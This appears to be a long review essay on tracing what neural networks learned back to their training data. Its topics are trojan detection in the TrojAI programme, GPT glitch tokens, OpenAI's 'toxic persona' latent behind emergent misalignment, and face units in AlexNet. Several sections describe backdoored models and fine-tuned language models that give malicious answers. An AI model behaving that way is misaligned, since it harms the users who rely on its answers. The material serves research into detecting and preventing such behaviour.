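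The largest programme in this area belongs to IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that working backwards to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. They consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models, which have an enormous number of possible inputs and can be triggered by an abstract idea.

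### What a correct answer proves

The fork result shows that an optimised image can contain something the network uses and learned from an identifiable set of training images. This is a success for the method, although the experimenters gave it a lot of help.

The researchers specified the class that every method optimised for. Without that information, a user would have to make and judge images for all 1,000 classes, most of which have no trojan. For triggers that work on only one class of photograph, the methods that insert patterns also used photographs of that class. Someone who recognised the green star got full marks without having to know that it works only on wallets.

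The list of options also helped. Casper and colleagues warn that people who have to choose among options may favour the right one by accident. Such a preference can easily be mistaken for recognition. When they gave the same questions to the image-and-text model CLIP, it put 63% confidence on the right answer for TABOR's noisy sandwich images, while only 12% of people chose that answer. The free guesses in the 2024 competition are stronger evidence here, though the entrants knew that each class had a trigger to find.

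Most importantly, the judges answered a question about what the images resembled, not about training data. The experimenters used their own records to link a fork in a picture to relabelled photographs of forks. None of the ten surveys used images from the network before the trojans were implanted, so they don't show how often people would have picked a fork anyway.

Without the records, a fork in the image for "cicada" could also have an innocent explanation, as the arms in the dumbbell images do. Photographs of cicadas may have happened to include forks, or the network may respond to a shape that cicadas and forks share.

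SNAFUE also found possible attacks that involve no planted trigger. In a ResNet-18, adding young children to a photograph can make a tandem bicycle look like a tricycle to the network, which Casper and colleagues attribute to bias in the dataset. Red and orange cars can also act as fiddler crabs, which they attribute to the way the network represents images. These explanations are plausible, but they are guesses about training based on pictures, and Casper and colleagues did not retrain the network to check them. SNAFUE's wrong answer in the competition, boxing gloves for "punching bag", missed the planted trigger but could well reflect an association that the network learned from ordinary photographs.

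*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports that most kinds of planted trigger have natural counterparts in networks trained on clean data. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and say that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that even with the training dataset, one cannot distinguish planted triggers from natural features without assuming something about how the data normally look. The paper's detection method assumes that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

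How common unplanned triggers are makes a large difference to what a picture proves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one class in 1,000 has a planted trigger. A method returns a clear image of some unrelated object for 80% of classes with a planted trigger and for 20% of the rest. When it returns such an image, the probability that someone planted the trigger is

(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.4%

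In the benchmark, that probability was 100% before anyone looked at a picture.

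## Glitch tokens: odd optimised prompts traced to missing training data

In early 2023 two researchers found that GPT models could not repeat certain strings, which nobody had planted as triggers. They guessed that the strings were missing from the models' training data, and other people could then check this guess against actual counts.

### Why text is hard to optimise

A separate program, the tokeniser, splits a language model's text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build the tokeniser before they train the model, often from different text. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very short pieces and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. Any string that is common enough in the text used to build the tokeniser becomes a single token, however odd it is. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a list of 50,257 tokens.

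Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, which training adjusts along with the other weights. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers. Related tokens tend to have similar embeddings.

Since words can't change gradually as pixels can, a program that optimises text could adjust the embeddings instead, but most points in embedding space match no token, so the result might not be text at all. Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried a compromise called the Gumbel-Softmax trick. In simplified form, they gave BERT a mixture of token embeddings eᵢ at each position:

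x = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ,  w = softmax(z / t)

The optimiser adjusts the numbers z, and the temperature t falls during the search. If two tokens have z values of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at t = 1, but the first has over 99.99% of the weight at t = 0.1. The mixture therefore ends up as nearly a single real token.

Bäuerle and Wexler tried to increase a neuron's activation by optimising a sentence that already activated it strongly, one of the top ten in a large corpus. This mostly failed, and the search often ended with a lower activation than it started with. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish.

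They found a likely reason by letting the program change only one word. The best word for one neuron in that sentence was "hands", but its weight became very small early on, when the input was still a mixture. As the temperature fell, the search could not return to "hands" and had to choose among three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so the search could not reach "for" in small steps. A word's absence from an optimised sentence is therefore poor evidence about what activates the neuron, and much poorer evidence about the training text.

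### Strings that GPT could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, optimised prompts to make a chosen next word as likely as possible. They adjusted embeddings, using a regulariser to keep them close to real tokens. They cautioned that an optimised image shows what a classifier has learned, not the kind of image it was trained on. But a few paragraphs later, they invited readers to "lament the state of the internet" that had led to their optimised prompts for the word "girl". Like the dumbbell example, this is an inference from an optimised input to the training data, and they report no text counts to support it.

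Rumbelow and Watkins found the strange strings while studying why their method worked, not in the optimised prompts. They sorted the token embeddings into clusters and looked up the real token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens had embeddings among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had wrongly guessed that they had the shortest embeddings.

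ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". A GPT-3 model asked to repeat " guiActiveUn" replied "You are a banana" about half the time. A similar test of every token then narrowed the list to 374 problem cases. Of these, 241 were classed as merely confused, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". The other 133 or so produced stalling, insults or unrelated words.

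The embeddings alone did not explain this behaviour. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report that the odd tokens lie near the average embedding in the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a separate model with the same tokeniser. In the largest GPT-2, they tend to lie as far from the average as possible. That model also repeated 43 of 85 odd tokens correctly after seeing three examples of repetition, while the other two repeated 18 and 17. All three repeated at least 82% of ordinary words and of nonsense strings. An unusual position in embedding space was therefore useful for finding suspicious tokens, but what counted as unusual depended on the model.

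Web searches and readers turned up the origins of the strings. Several were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards one post at a time. Willison suggests in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that this token refers to the forum's top contributor, davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts. Other strings appeared in the code of online shops, in Minecraft crash logs and in *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, which collects these origins, claims to explain only how the strings got into the token list, not why models fail on them.

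### What training does to an absent token

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a "possible, partial explanation" for glitch tokens. The developers built the tokeniser from scraped web pages, where a username might occur often enough to get its own token. They then trained the models on more carefully selected text, which may have left out forum threads full of numbers. The token would then have appeared rarely or never in training, so its embedding might have stayed close to its random starting values.

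Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this into a test by working out what should happen to such a token's weights. Many models use one table of embeddings to read tokens and another to predict them. If a token is absent from a batch, the loss gives no reason to change its row in the input table. The row can still shrink because of weight decay, a common rule that pulls weights towards zero:

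e ← (1 − ηλ)e

Here η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. With invented values of η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, an unused embedding loses over 99% of its length in 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, it stays at its starting value, which is usually also small. A very short input embedding is therefore a sign that the token was rare or absent in the training data.

The output table behaves differently because the model gives every token a probability at every step. Let uᵢ be a token's output embedding, h the model's internal vector just before the prediction, and pᵢ the token's predicted probability. For the usual loss, the gradient is

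∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)h

where yᵢ is 1 if the token is the correct next token and 0 if it is not. For a token that never occurs, yᵢ is always 0, so every update pushes uᵢ away from h. All absent tokens receive similar pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore averaged the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, and measured the angle between this average and every other token's output embedding.

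The derivation also shows that an absent token's embedding can move away from its starting values, contrary to part of the original guess. GPT-2 uses a single table for input and output, so the embedding still receives updates from the output side, but not the ones that would give it a meaning of its own.

### Comparing the guess with counts

The most direct check is to count how often the strings appear in the training text. OpenAI has not released GPT-2's training text, but other people have made an imitation called OpenWebText. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" appear 0 times in it, and " petertodd" 29 times. It also describes how byte-pair encoding can produce rare tokens by keeping the intermediate pieces of a merge. For example, " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary even though the tokeniser nearly always merges it into " TheNitromeFan".

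*Glitch token catalog*, which searched the same collection, found that most known glitch tokens were rare, but some were very common. The token ".[" occurs in 20,604 of the collection's 20,610 files, mostly in Wikipedia references. The post suggests that a common token can still cause trouble if it rarely helps to predict what follows, but did not test this properly. The exceptions still show that rarity can't explain every token on the original list.

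Land and Bartolo had better data for OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers supplied counts of each token in the first pass through the training text. The indicators correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude, for common tokens as well as rare ones. This is hard to explain unless the embeddings carry information about frequency.

The researchers also checked whether the suspicious tokens caused failures. They wrote repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to output a normal token, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed 175 of the 993 OLMo tokens that the indicator ranked as most suspicious. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed only 16 more, for a total of 191.

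They applied the method to 24 models in all. Models that share a tokeniser but learned from different text allow a useful comparison:

| Tokeniser | Model | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J 6B | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 / 993 |

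The developers of GPT-NeoX trained both the tokeniser and the model on the same text collection, the Pile, and almost no tokens failed. Pythia, also trained on the Pile, had a similar result. OLMo used the same tokeniser but was trained on other text, and it had more than ten times as many failures. One would expect this if the failures came from a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's.

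Other differences between the models in the table can also affect the number of confirmed glitch tokens. Two sizes of Google's Gemma share a tokeniser, yet Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 glitch tokens in the smaller one and 800 in the larger. The count therefore doesn't directly measure how much training text was missing.

The most famous glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", does not fit the pattern neatly. Land and Bartolo confirmed it in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although it is absent from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training text. The original text may have contained the token a few times, or GPT-2 may have been able to copy it well enough to pass their test. The general link between glitch tokens and missing training data is much better established than the history of this one token.

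The data used to train the tokeniser for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, are public. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document about the maximum length of Java variable names, and several Swiss German dialect words to one file of solutions for a word game. Part of a model can rarely be traced to its source this exactly, but these findings concern the token list rather than what the model learned.

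### Reading gpt-oss's embeddings

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, whose token list extends the one used for GPT-4o. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss*, gives the list's size as 201,088 tokens and describes the training data only broadly, as trillions of tokens of text. The following month, fi-le used the model's embeddings to infer more about that data in *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*.

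*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* concludes that about 936 tokens probably never occurred in training, because their embeddings are very short. Readers questioned its assumption about weight decay. One commenter on the forum version pointed out that an embedding's length depends on many factors and that the conclusion needs controlled experiments. The criticism is fair, although Land and Bartolo's argument suggests that absent tokens could have short embeddings even without decay.

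At the other end of the range, some of the longest embeddings belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling, spam and adult websites. Long embeddings would normally suggest that these tokens were common in the training text, but when fi-le asked GPT-5 and related models to translate about 50 of them, the models often failed. GPT-5 was right in all four attempts for 18 of the tokens and wrong in all four for 19. Claude 4, the control, translated every phrase correctly, so the phrases themselves were not the problem. The article does not explain why poorly understood tokens would have such long embeddings.

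The correct translations led fi-le to conclude that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. If a model reliably translates an unusual token, that token very probably appeared in its training data, but the phrase could have come from a list of banned words instead of an adult website, and fi-le notes that GitHub hosts such lists. Phrases with more search results on GitHub tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448), but they may just be more common everywhere. OpenAI's training text is not public, so outsiders cannot count the phrases as they could for OLMo. Some of these phrases plausibly occurred in training, but their source remains unconfirmed.

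### Why this guess could be checked

Rumbelow and Watkins's guess did better than most inferences about training data because it was about how often particular strings occurred. Anyone with the text can count them, and the count doesn't depend on whether a person sees an arm or a forged painting in a set of examples. The guess also implied results they had not checked, such as the low number of failures in models trained on the tokeniser's own text.

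Glitch tokens were easier to trace to missing training data because each token has its own row in the input table. Unlike most weights, a row receives updates from the loss only when its token appears, so it keeps an unusually separate record of whether the token appeared in training. Concepts such as wheels or doubts about authenticity have no row of their own, so they leave no comparable record.

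A developer could still put " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a few thousand ordinary sentences, train the same model again, and see how many occurrences it needs before it can repeat the word. The counts from OLMo make it likely that the model would learn to do so, but they don't show how many occurrences it would need or explain why GPT-3 answered one absent token with "banana" and others with insults.

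## The "toxic persona" latent: from activating text to a claim about pretraining

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses a vast amount of general text, and fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. They called this broad effect of narrow fine-tuning emergent misalignment.

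In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of this misalignment. They found an SAE latent they named "toxic persona" and suggested that the model may have learned such personas during pretraining. They tested the latent's effect on behaviour directly, but their evidence for its origin was largely the texts that activate it.

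### How OpenAI found the latent

The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They then fine-tuned the chat version of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote the bad answers.

Next, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit malicious answers, and calculated for each latent i

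Δᵢ = average zᵢ in the fine-tuned model − average zᵢ in the original model

They averaged these differences over nine misaligned models and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 is the one with the tenth largest increase. They took the top 1,000 and tested each by steering, which means adding the latent's direction d to the model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αd

A large α can turn the output into gibberish, so they used the largest α that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Latent #10 increased misalignment the most. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

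To interpret the latent, the team searched two public collections of text for the examples that activated it most strongly. In WebText, a collection of web pages, these were mostly speech by morally questionable characters. One was a transcript of German airmen joking about targets they had attacked in the Second World War, and another was a news report about an Australian award for the year's most sexist public remarks. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the top examples were offensive passages and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules. The latent responds especially to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Its peak activation is higher on such a prompt than on a harmless one 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time.

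The latent's apparent theme depends partly on the text searched, as with BERT's neurons. A reader might guess from the web pages alone that the latent came from war stories and quoted insults, but from the chats alone that it came from jailbreaks. Even the web examples suggest different sources, since the report on the award criticises sexist remarks instead of making them.

### Three causal claims

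The finding is easy to overstate because it combines three claims:

| Claim | Direct test | Evidence from OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| The latent affects GPT-4o's behaviour | Change the latent's activity without changing the weights | Steering in both directions |
| Fine-tuning data change how active the latent is | Fine-tune copies of one model on different data | Comparison of models trained on good and bad answers |
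| Particular pretraining text created the latent | Pretrain again without that text | Only the texts that activate the latent |

The claim about behaviour has good support, including from other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of answers misaligned. Steering 126 latents whose descriptions looked relevant produced misalignment in 25 cases. For Gemma 3 27B, steering the strongest latent raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% for the most harmful fine-tuning.

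To test whether pushing a model hard in any direction makes it misbehave, Vetter and colleagues also steered latents chosen at random from those whose activity had increased most. In three of the models, the best coherent misalignment rate for a random latent averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected latents, so the direction of steering matters.

However, fine-tuning does not always cause misalignment through the latents that can produce it. Subtracting the strongest latents in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 from fine-tuned models did not consistently reduce misalignment. OpenAI's latent #10 could produce misalignment, and subtracting it did reduce misalignment, but it doesn't explain all of the fine-tuned models' behavior. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which some of those models also made.

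### From bad answers to a more active latent

OpenAI's comparison of fine-tuned models resembles a retraining test, because the good and bad datasets contained different answers to the same questions. Finding the same unit again is also much easier than usual. A short fine-tuning run probably leaves most of the model's activation space intact, so OpenAI could use one SAE for all the models.

The increase in latent #10's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The latent was already substantially more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were bad, but only at 75% in the code experiment.

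To find out why fine-tuning would make the latent more active, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with it and measured the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. A more active latent therefore makes bad advice easier to predict, so training on bad advice can lower the loss by increasing the latent's activity. Steering with other latents might also have lowered the loss, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning relies on #10 alone.

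The effect also seems to depend on who wrote the bad answers. The latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, such as incorrect maths answers and vulnerable code.

### Finding the examples responsible

Comparing whole datasets doesn't show which examples within them matter. To find those examples, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) adapts influence functions, which use gradients instead of retraining to estimate a training example's effect. Influence functions usually estimate the effect on the model's loss on a particular test answer. *Concept Influence* replaces that loss with the activation along a direction v, such as an SAE latent or a direction for an "evil" persona.

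The change makes the results less dependent on the wording of the test answer. In one example, the answer recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions ranked training examples about subjects such as legal terms and tax relief as the most influential, while Concept Influence ranked examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest.

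The team tested the rankings by retraining models on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in maths solutions. Another language model scored how evil the retrained models' answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the score substantially, and training only on those examples raised it. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave a score near 1, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave scores about ten times higher. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset.

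Kowal and colleagues also derived faster approximations, and the simplest one bears directly on how people interpret activating examples. It leaves out the gradients and the answer that the model would have given by itself. For a training question x with answer y, what remains is

score(x, y) = v · a(x, y)

where a(x, y) is the vector of activations. The highest-scoring examples are simply the maximally activating examples in the fine-tuning data. Treating them as the causes of a behaviour is therefore a rough approximation to influence, and the derivation shows which steps it omits.

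The approximation can work well. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations in OpenAssistant, a human-written dataset, raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the approximation ranked as safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score.

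But it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples among the maths solutions. A wrong sum has no evil content, so it may not activate a direction for evil, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model behave worse. If the same happens in pretraining, the text that most shaped the toxic persona latent might be missing from its top-activating examples.

Another method, described by Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, separates two ways in which an example can affect refusal. The researchers chose 75 SAE latents in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear model

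Y ≈ XW

where X contains the latents' activations on a set of test prompts, Y contains the log-probability that the model answers "I can't", and W gives each latent a weight. After one training step on a single example, they measured the changes in X and Y and estimated

ΔW ≈ (∂W/∂X) ΔX + (∂W/∂Y) ΔY

The ΔX part is the feature-activation path, where the example changes how active the latents are, and the ΔY part is the output path, where it changes the tendency to refuse. One latent responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Training on refusals of harmful prompts affected its activity about as much as training on helpful answers to harmless prompts did, but the refusals had a larger effect on its weight because they changed the output more.

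The linear model is not very accurate. Its predictions of whether Llama would refuse were right 64% to 70% of the time, and on one set of prompts it was only 1.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. So an example could strongly affect refusal in ways that W doesn't capture.

Habibi and colleagues also tested the method by retraining. Llama handled 85% of 200 test prompts correctly before fine-tuning and 79.5% after fine-tuning on all 200 examples. When the team left out the examples that the method had flagged and a person had confirmed as unsuitable, the fine-tuned model scored 84%. That gain is nine prompts from one training seed, and the team did not compare it with removing the same number of random examples.

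Both methods cover only fine-tuning data and start from directions that already exist in the model. Both also evaluate the retrained models by their behaviour, so the retraining itself does not show how active the latents became.

### Was the persona there before fine-tuning?

OpenAI trained its SAE on the base model, so the direction of latent #10 was available before anyone fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this timing matters. Some earlier researchers calculated a direction by comparing a misaligned model with the model it came from. Removing one such direction reduced misalignment from 17% to 0.25%, but a direction found this way may be a product of the fine-tuning. OpenAI's team selected #10 after fine-tuning, but from a list it had fixed beforehand.

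*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds evidence from OLMo-3-7B, extracting directions for four character traits from successive pretraining checkpoints. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The directions kept changing from checkpoint to checkpoint and became stable towards the end of pretraining.

These results make it very likely that pretraining produces persona directions, although the study did not track OpenAI's latent. Comparing checkpoints also doesn't identify which text produced the directions.

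### Searching a million web pages

Vetter and colleagues tried to find that text. Because the four models' pretraining data are not public, they searched a million web pages from Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection. For each of 23 latents that could induce misalignment, they ranked the pages by average activation. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs.

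They then fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for a latent. The latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the pages can influence it. But each model already had the latent before fine-tuning, and the researchers chose the pages because they activate it. The pages could make the latent more active even if they contributed nothing when it first formed.

The pages also failed to produce clear emergent misalignment. After GPT-4o-mini had tidied up their formatting while keeping the content, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. The results changed when GPT-4o-mini instead used the pages as inspiration for new questions and answers:

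| Source of the new questions and answers | Misaligned answers, Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Top pages for a latent | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| Random pages | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The difference between top and random pages suggests that the content matters. The original pages failed, which suggests that the question-and-answer format or the model-written style matters too. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that human-written data barely activated latent #10.

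Vetter and colleagues say that their search does not establish that these pages helped to create the latents. The top 1,000 pages are only 0.1% of the collection. Average activation was 3 to 15 times lower by rank 30,000, but there are so many pages between those ranks that their combined effect on training could be larger than that of the top 1,000. A direct test would add or remove such pages during pretraining, which the team could not afford.

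### Experiments that changed the pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed related text and pretrained models again to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and then trained on about 50 billion more. For one model, they used a list of terms to remove text about AI and evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000. For two others, they kept this text and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved badly or well, which made up about 1% of the data.

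The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The added documents covered situations from the article-based scenarios but not the textbook-based ones.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
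| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect. The smaller differences are less certain because the team could not repeat the runs with other seeds; one run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip. After the same chat training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, so the effect of pretraining text does not simply persist through chat training.

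This is good evidence that pretraining text can affect behaviour, but the study did not measure a persona latent. The filter also targeted different text from the pages that activate latent #10. It would probably have kept most transcripts of cruel airmen and stories about human villains. Tice and colleagues also report that their approach did not prevent emergent misalignment. That result is weak evidence about the latent's origin, because adding documents about well-behaved AI does not remove the text about villains.

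*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) comes closer because it examines the models' internal activations. The researchers trained models on different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were better at recognising toxic content, and their features for toxicity overlapped less with other features. These models initially produced more toxic output, but this was easier to reduce after pretraining.

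So the amount of toxic text in pretraining can change how a model represents toxicity. But a direction for toxic language doesn't necessarily represent a toxic character, and the result doesn't show whether novels, forum arguments or news reports matter most.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could run a more direct test without pretraining new ones. They could look for a persona direction in each of the four models using the same prompts, and compare how well it distinguishes villainous from ordinary speech. If the direction is just as clear in the filtered model, text about AI is very unlikely to be its main source. To test the role of the villains and quoted insults that activate latent #10, researchers would still have to remove that text from the training data and pretrain again.

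## Withheld faces and varied game levels: retraining on changed data

Removing a subject from the training data and retraining from scratch is much more practical with a small image classifier. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed the faces from ImageNet, trained the classifier AlexNet on what was left, and found that a few of its channels still responded to faces.

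Their question came from neuroscience. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys that never saw a face. These monkeys, much like the comparison animal missing from the macaque study in the first section, did not develop face patches, the brain regions that respond mainly to faces. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review, the carers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and regions for hands, bodies and scenes formed as usual. A monkey may still inherit some plan for processing faces that needs experience to develop, whereas nobody builds such a plan into a neural network.

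### AlexNet without faces

ImageNet has no class for faces, but many of its photographs include people. Xu and colleagues ran a face detector over the images, then two people checked them. The team dropped every image that either person thought contained the face of a human or another primate, or a humanlike face in a drawing, cartoon or object. They also dropped every class with fewer than 640 images left. This reduced the training set from 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes to 662,619 images in 736 classes.

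To find face channels, they showed the network 204 categories of objects and one of faces, and recorded the average activation of each of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer. A channel counted as face-selective if faces activated it more than any other category, by a statistically significant margin over the runner-up. They then measured how selective it was in two ways. The selective ratio is the average activation for faces divided by that for the runner-up. The other measure, lifetime sparseness, takes all n categories into account:

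S = (Σ rᵢ/n)² / (Σ rᵢ²/n)

Here rᵢ is the channel's average activation for category i, rescaled between 0 and 1. S is 1 if the channel responds equally to every category and 1/n if it responds to only one.

| | Normal AlexNet | AlexNet trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels | 4 | 2 |
| Average selective ratio (range) | 3.63 (1.43–6.66) | 1.29 (1.22–1.36) |
| Average S of these channels | 0.25 | 0.71 |
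| Accuracy at recognising faces as faces | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |

For the two accuracy figures, the team trained new classifiers on the layer's activations, using photographs of faces.

Faces activated the deprived network's face channels only 29% more than the next-strongest category did. These channels responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, whereas the normal network's channels responded more to upright ones. Across the whole layer, the deprived network's activations for faces were more like its activations for bowling pins, a category neither network had learned.

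### Objections to the face experiment

In one of two reviews published by eLife, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher liked the question behind an earlier version of *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, but thought that two weakly selective channels were far from a specialised system for faces. She also objected to how the paper compared the networks' ability to tell people apart. The normal AlexNet had seen faces but had never learned to distinguish individuals, and an AlexNet trained to do so gets about 85% right. Similar scores therefore show that both networks are poor at the task, not that the deprived one had lost nothing.

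The second reviewer worried that the channels might not be responding to faces, because the photographs of faces and objects came from different collections and could differ in resolution, contrast or background. The reviewer also pointed out that the results came from a single run, which is a serious problem when comparing counts as small as two channels and four.

In the published paper, Xu and colleagues tested the channels again with pictures of faces and tools from brain-scanning research, and the channels still responded more strongly to faces. They also trained five more deprived networks from different starting weights. Each had one or two face-selective channels, again less selective than those of the normal network. This is fairly good evidence that face-selective channels can form without pictures of human faces.

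The amount of selectivity that faces add is less certain. The comparison relies on a single normal network, a ready-made AlexNet from the software library PyTorch, which was trained on nearly twice as many images and possibly with different settings. The ratios suggest that faces account for most of the selectivity, since the deprived channels exceed a ratio of 1 by 0.29 and the normal ones by 2.63, but some of that gap could come from the larger dataset or the extra classes.

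Kanwisher also objected that the deprived network had still seen cats and dogs. A dog's face also has two eyes above a nose, and ImageNet contains many dogs. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks on a smaller collection of objects, with and without the animals. They then froze every layer except the last, which they trained to separate faces from objects. Even the networks trained without animals showed some human-like behaviour, such as a tendency to mistake face-like objects for real faces.

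This makes the dogs less of a worry, but it doesn't show that any one unit was already a face detector. The last layer was trained on thousands of photographs of faces, so the experiment shows only that the earlier layers hold enough information to recognise a face. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used pretrained ImageNet networks and assumed that these had not been trained on human faces, because ImageNet's maintainers blurred the faces in 2021. But Xu and colleagues found many faces in the 2012 version, and pretrained networks may well have learned from unblurred images.

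### Face units in a network with no training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, avoided the problem of leftover faces by not training the network. They gave AlexNet random weights and looked for face-selective units in the same layer, counting each position in a channel as a separate unit (13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units). They classed a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of five other categories: hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, 250 units per network, or about 0.6%, were face-selective.

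The selected units also preferred faces in four new sets of pictures, which luck would not explain. This check matters because, with so many units to choose from, some will pass the original test by luck. Simple differences between the photographs are also an unlikely explanation, because the team had matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position. The units responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects, so they seem to depend on how the parts of a face are arranged.

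Baek and colleagues then made preferred images for these units. One of their two methods used a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, so any face in the result could have come partly from the generator. The other method, reverse correlation, used no photographs. It began with 2,500 images xᵢ of light and dark blobs in random places, and added them up in proportion to the unit's activation a:

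P = Σ a(xᵢ) xᵢ

The program then added new blobs to P, measured the activations again, and repeated this 100 times. Both methods produced face-like images.

So a unit can have a face-like preferred image even in an untrained network. The researchers used faces only as probe data, to choose which units to study. A similar image from a trained network therefore does not show that training on faces, or any training at all, was necessary for the unit.

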